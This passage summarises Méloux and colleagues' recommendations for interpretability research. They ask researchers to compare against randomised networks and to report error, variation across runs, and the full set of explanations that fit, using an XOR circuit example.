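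Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report the remaining error, how much the explanation varies between datasets and training runs, and how it compares with the same analysis of a fully or partly randomised network. The comparison can need little computation. If the real network scores higher than all 20 randomised versions, the chance of this happening without a real difference is 1/21, or just under 5%. They add that the pragmatic approach also needs these checks, because a score on a useful task can be misleading without a comparison. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses.

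One recommendation is to report the whole set when several explanations fit equally well. That is easy for the XOR circuit, where six labellings cover all 24 readings. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so a researcher would have to run a search many times and report the range of results. Even then, a single search method may miss whole families of explanations. Asking fewer questions would not reduce the number of explanations that fit, because any explanation that answers all the original questions correctly also answers any subset of them correctly.
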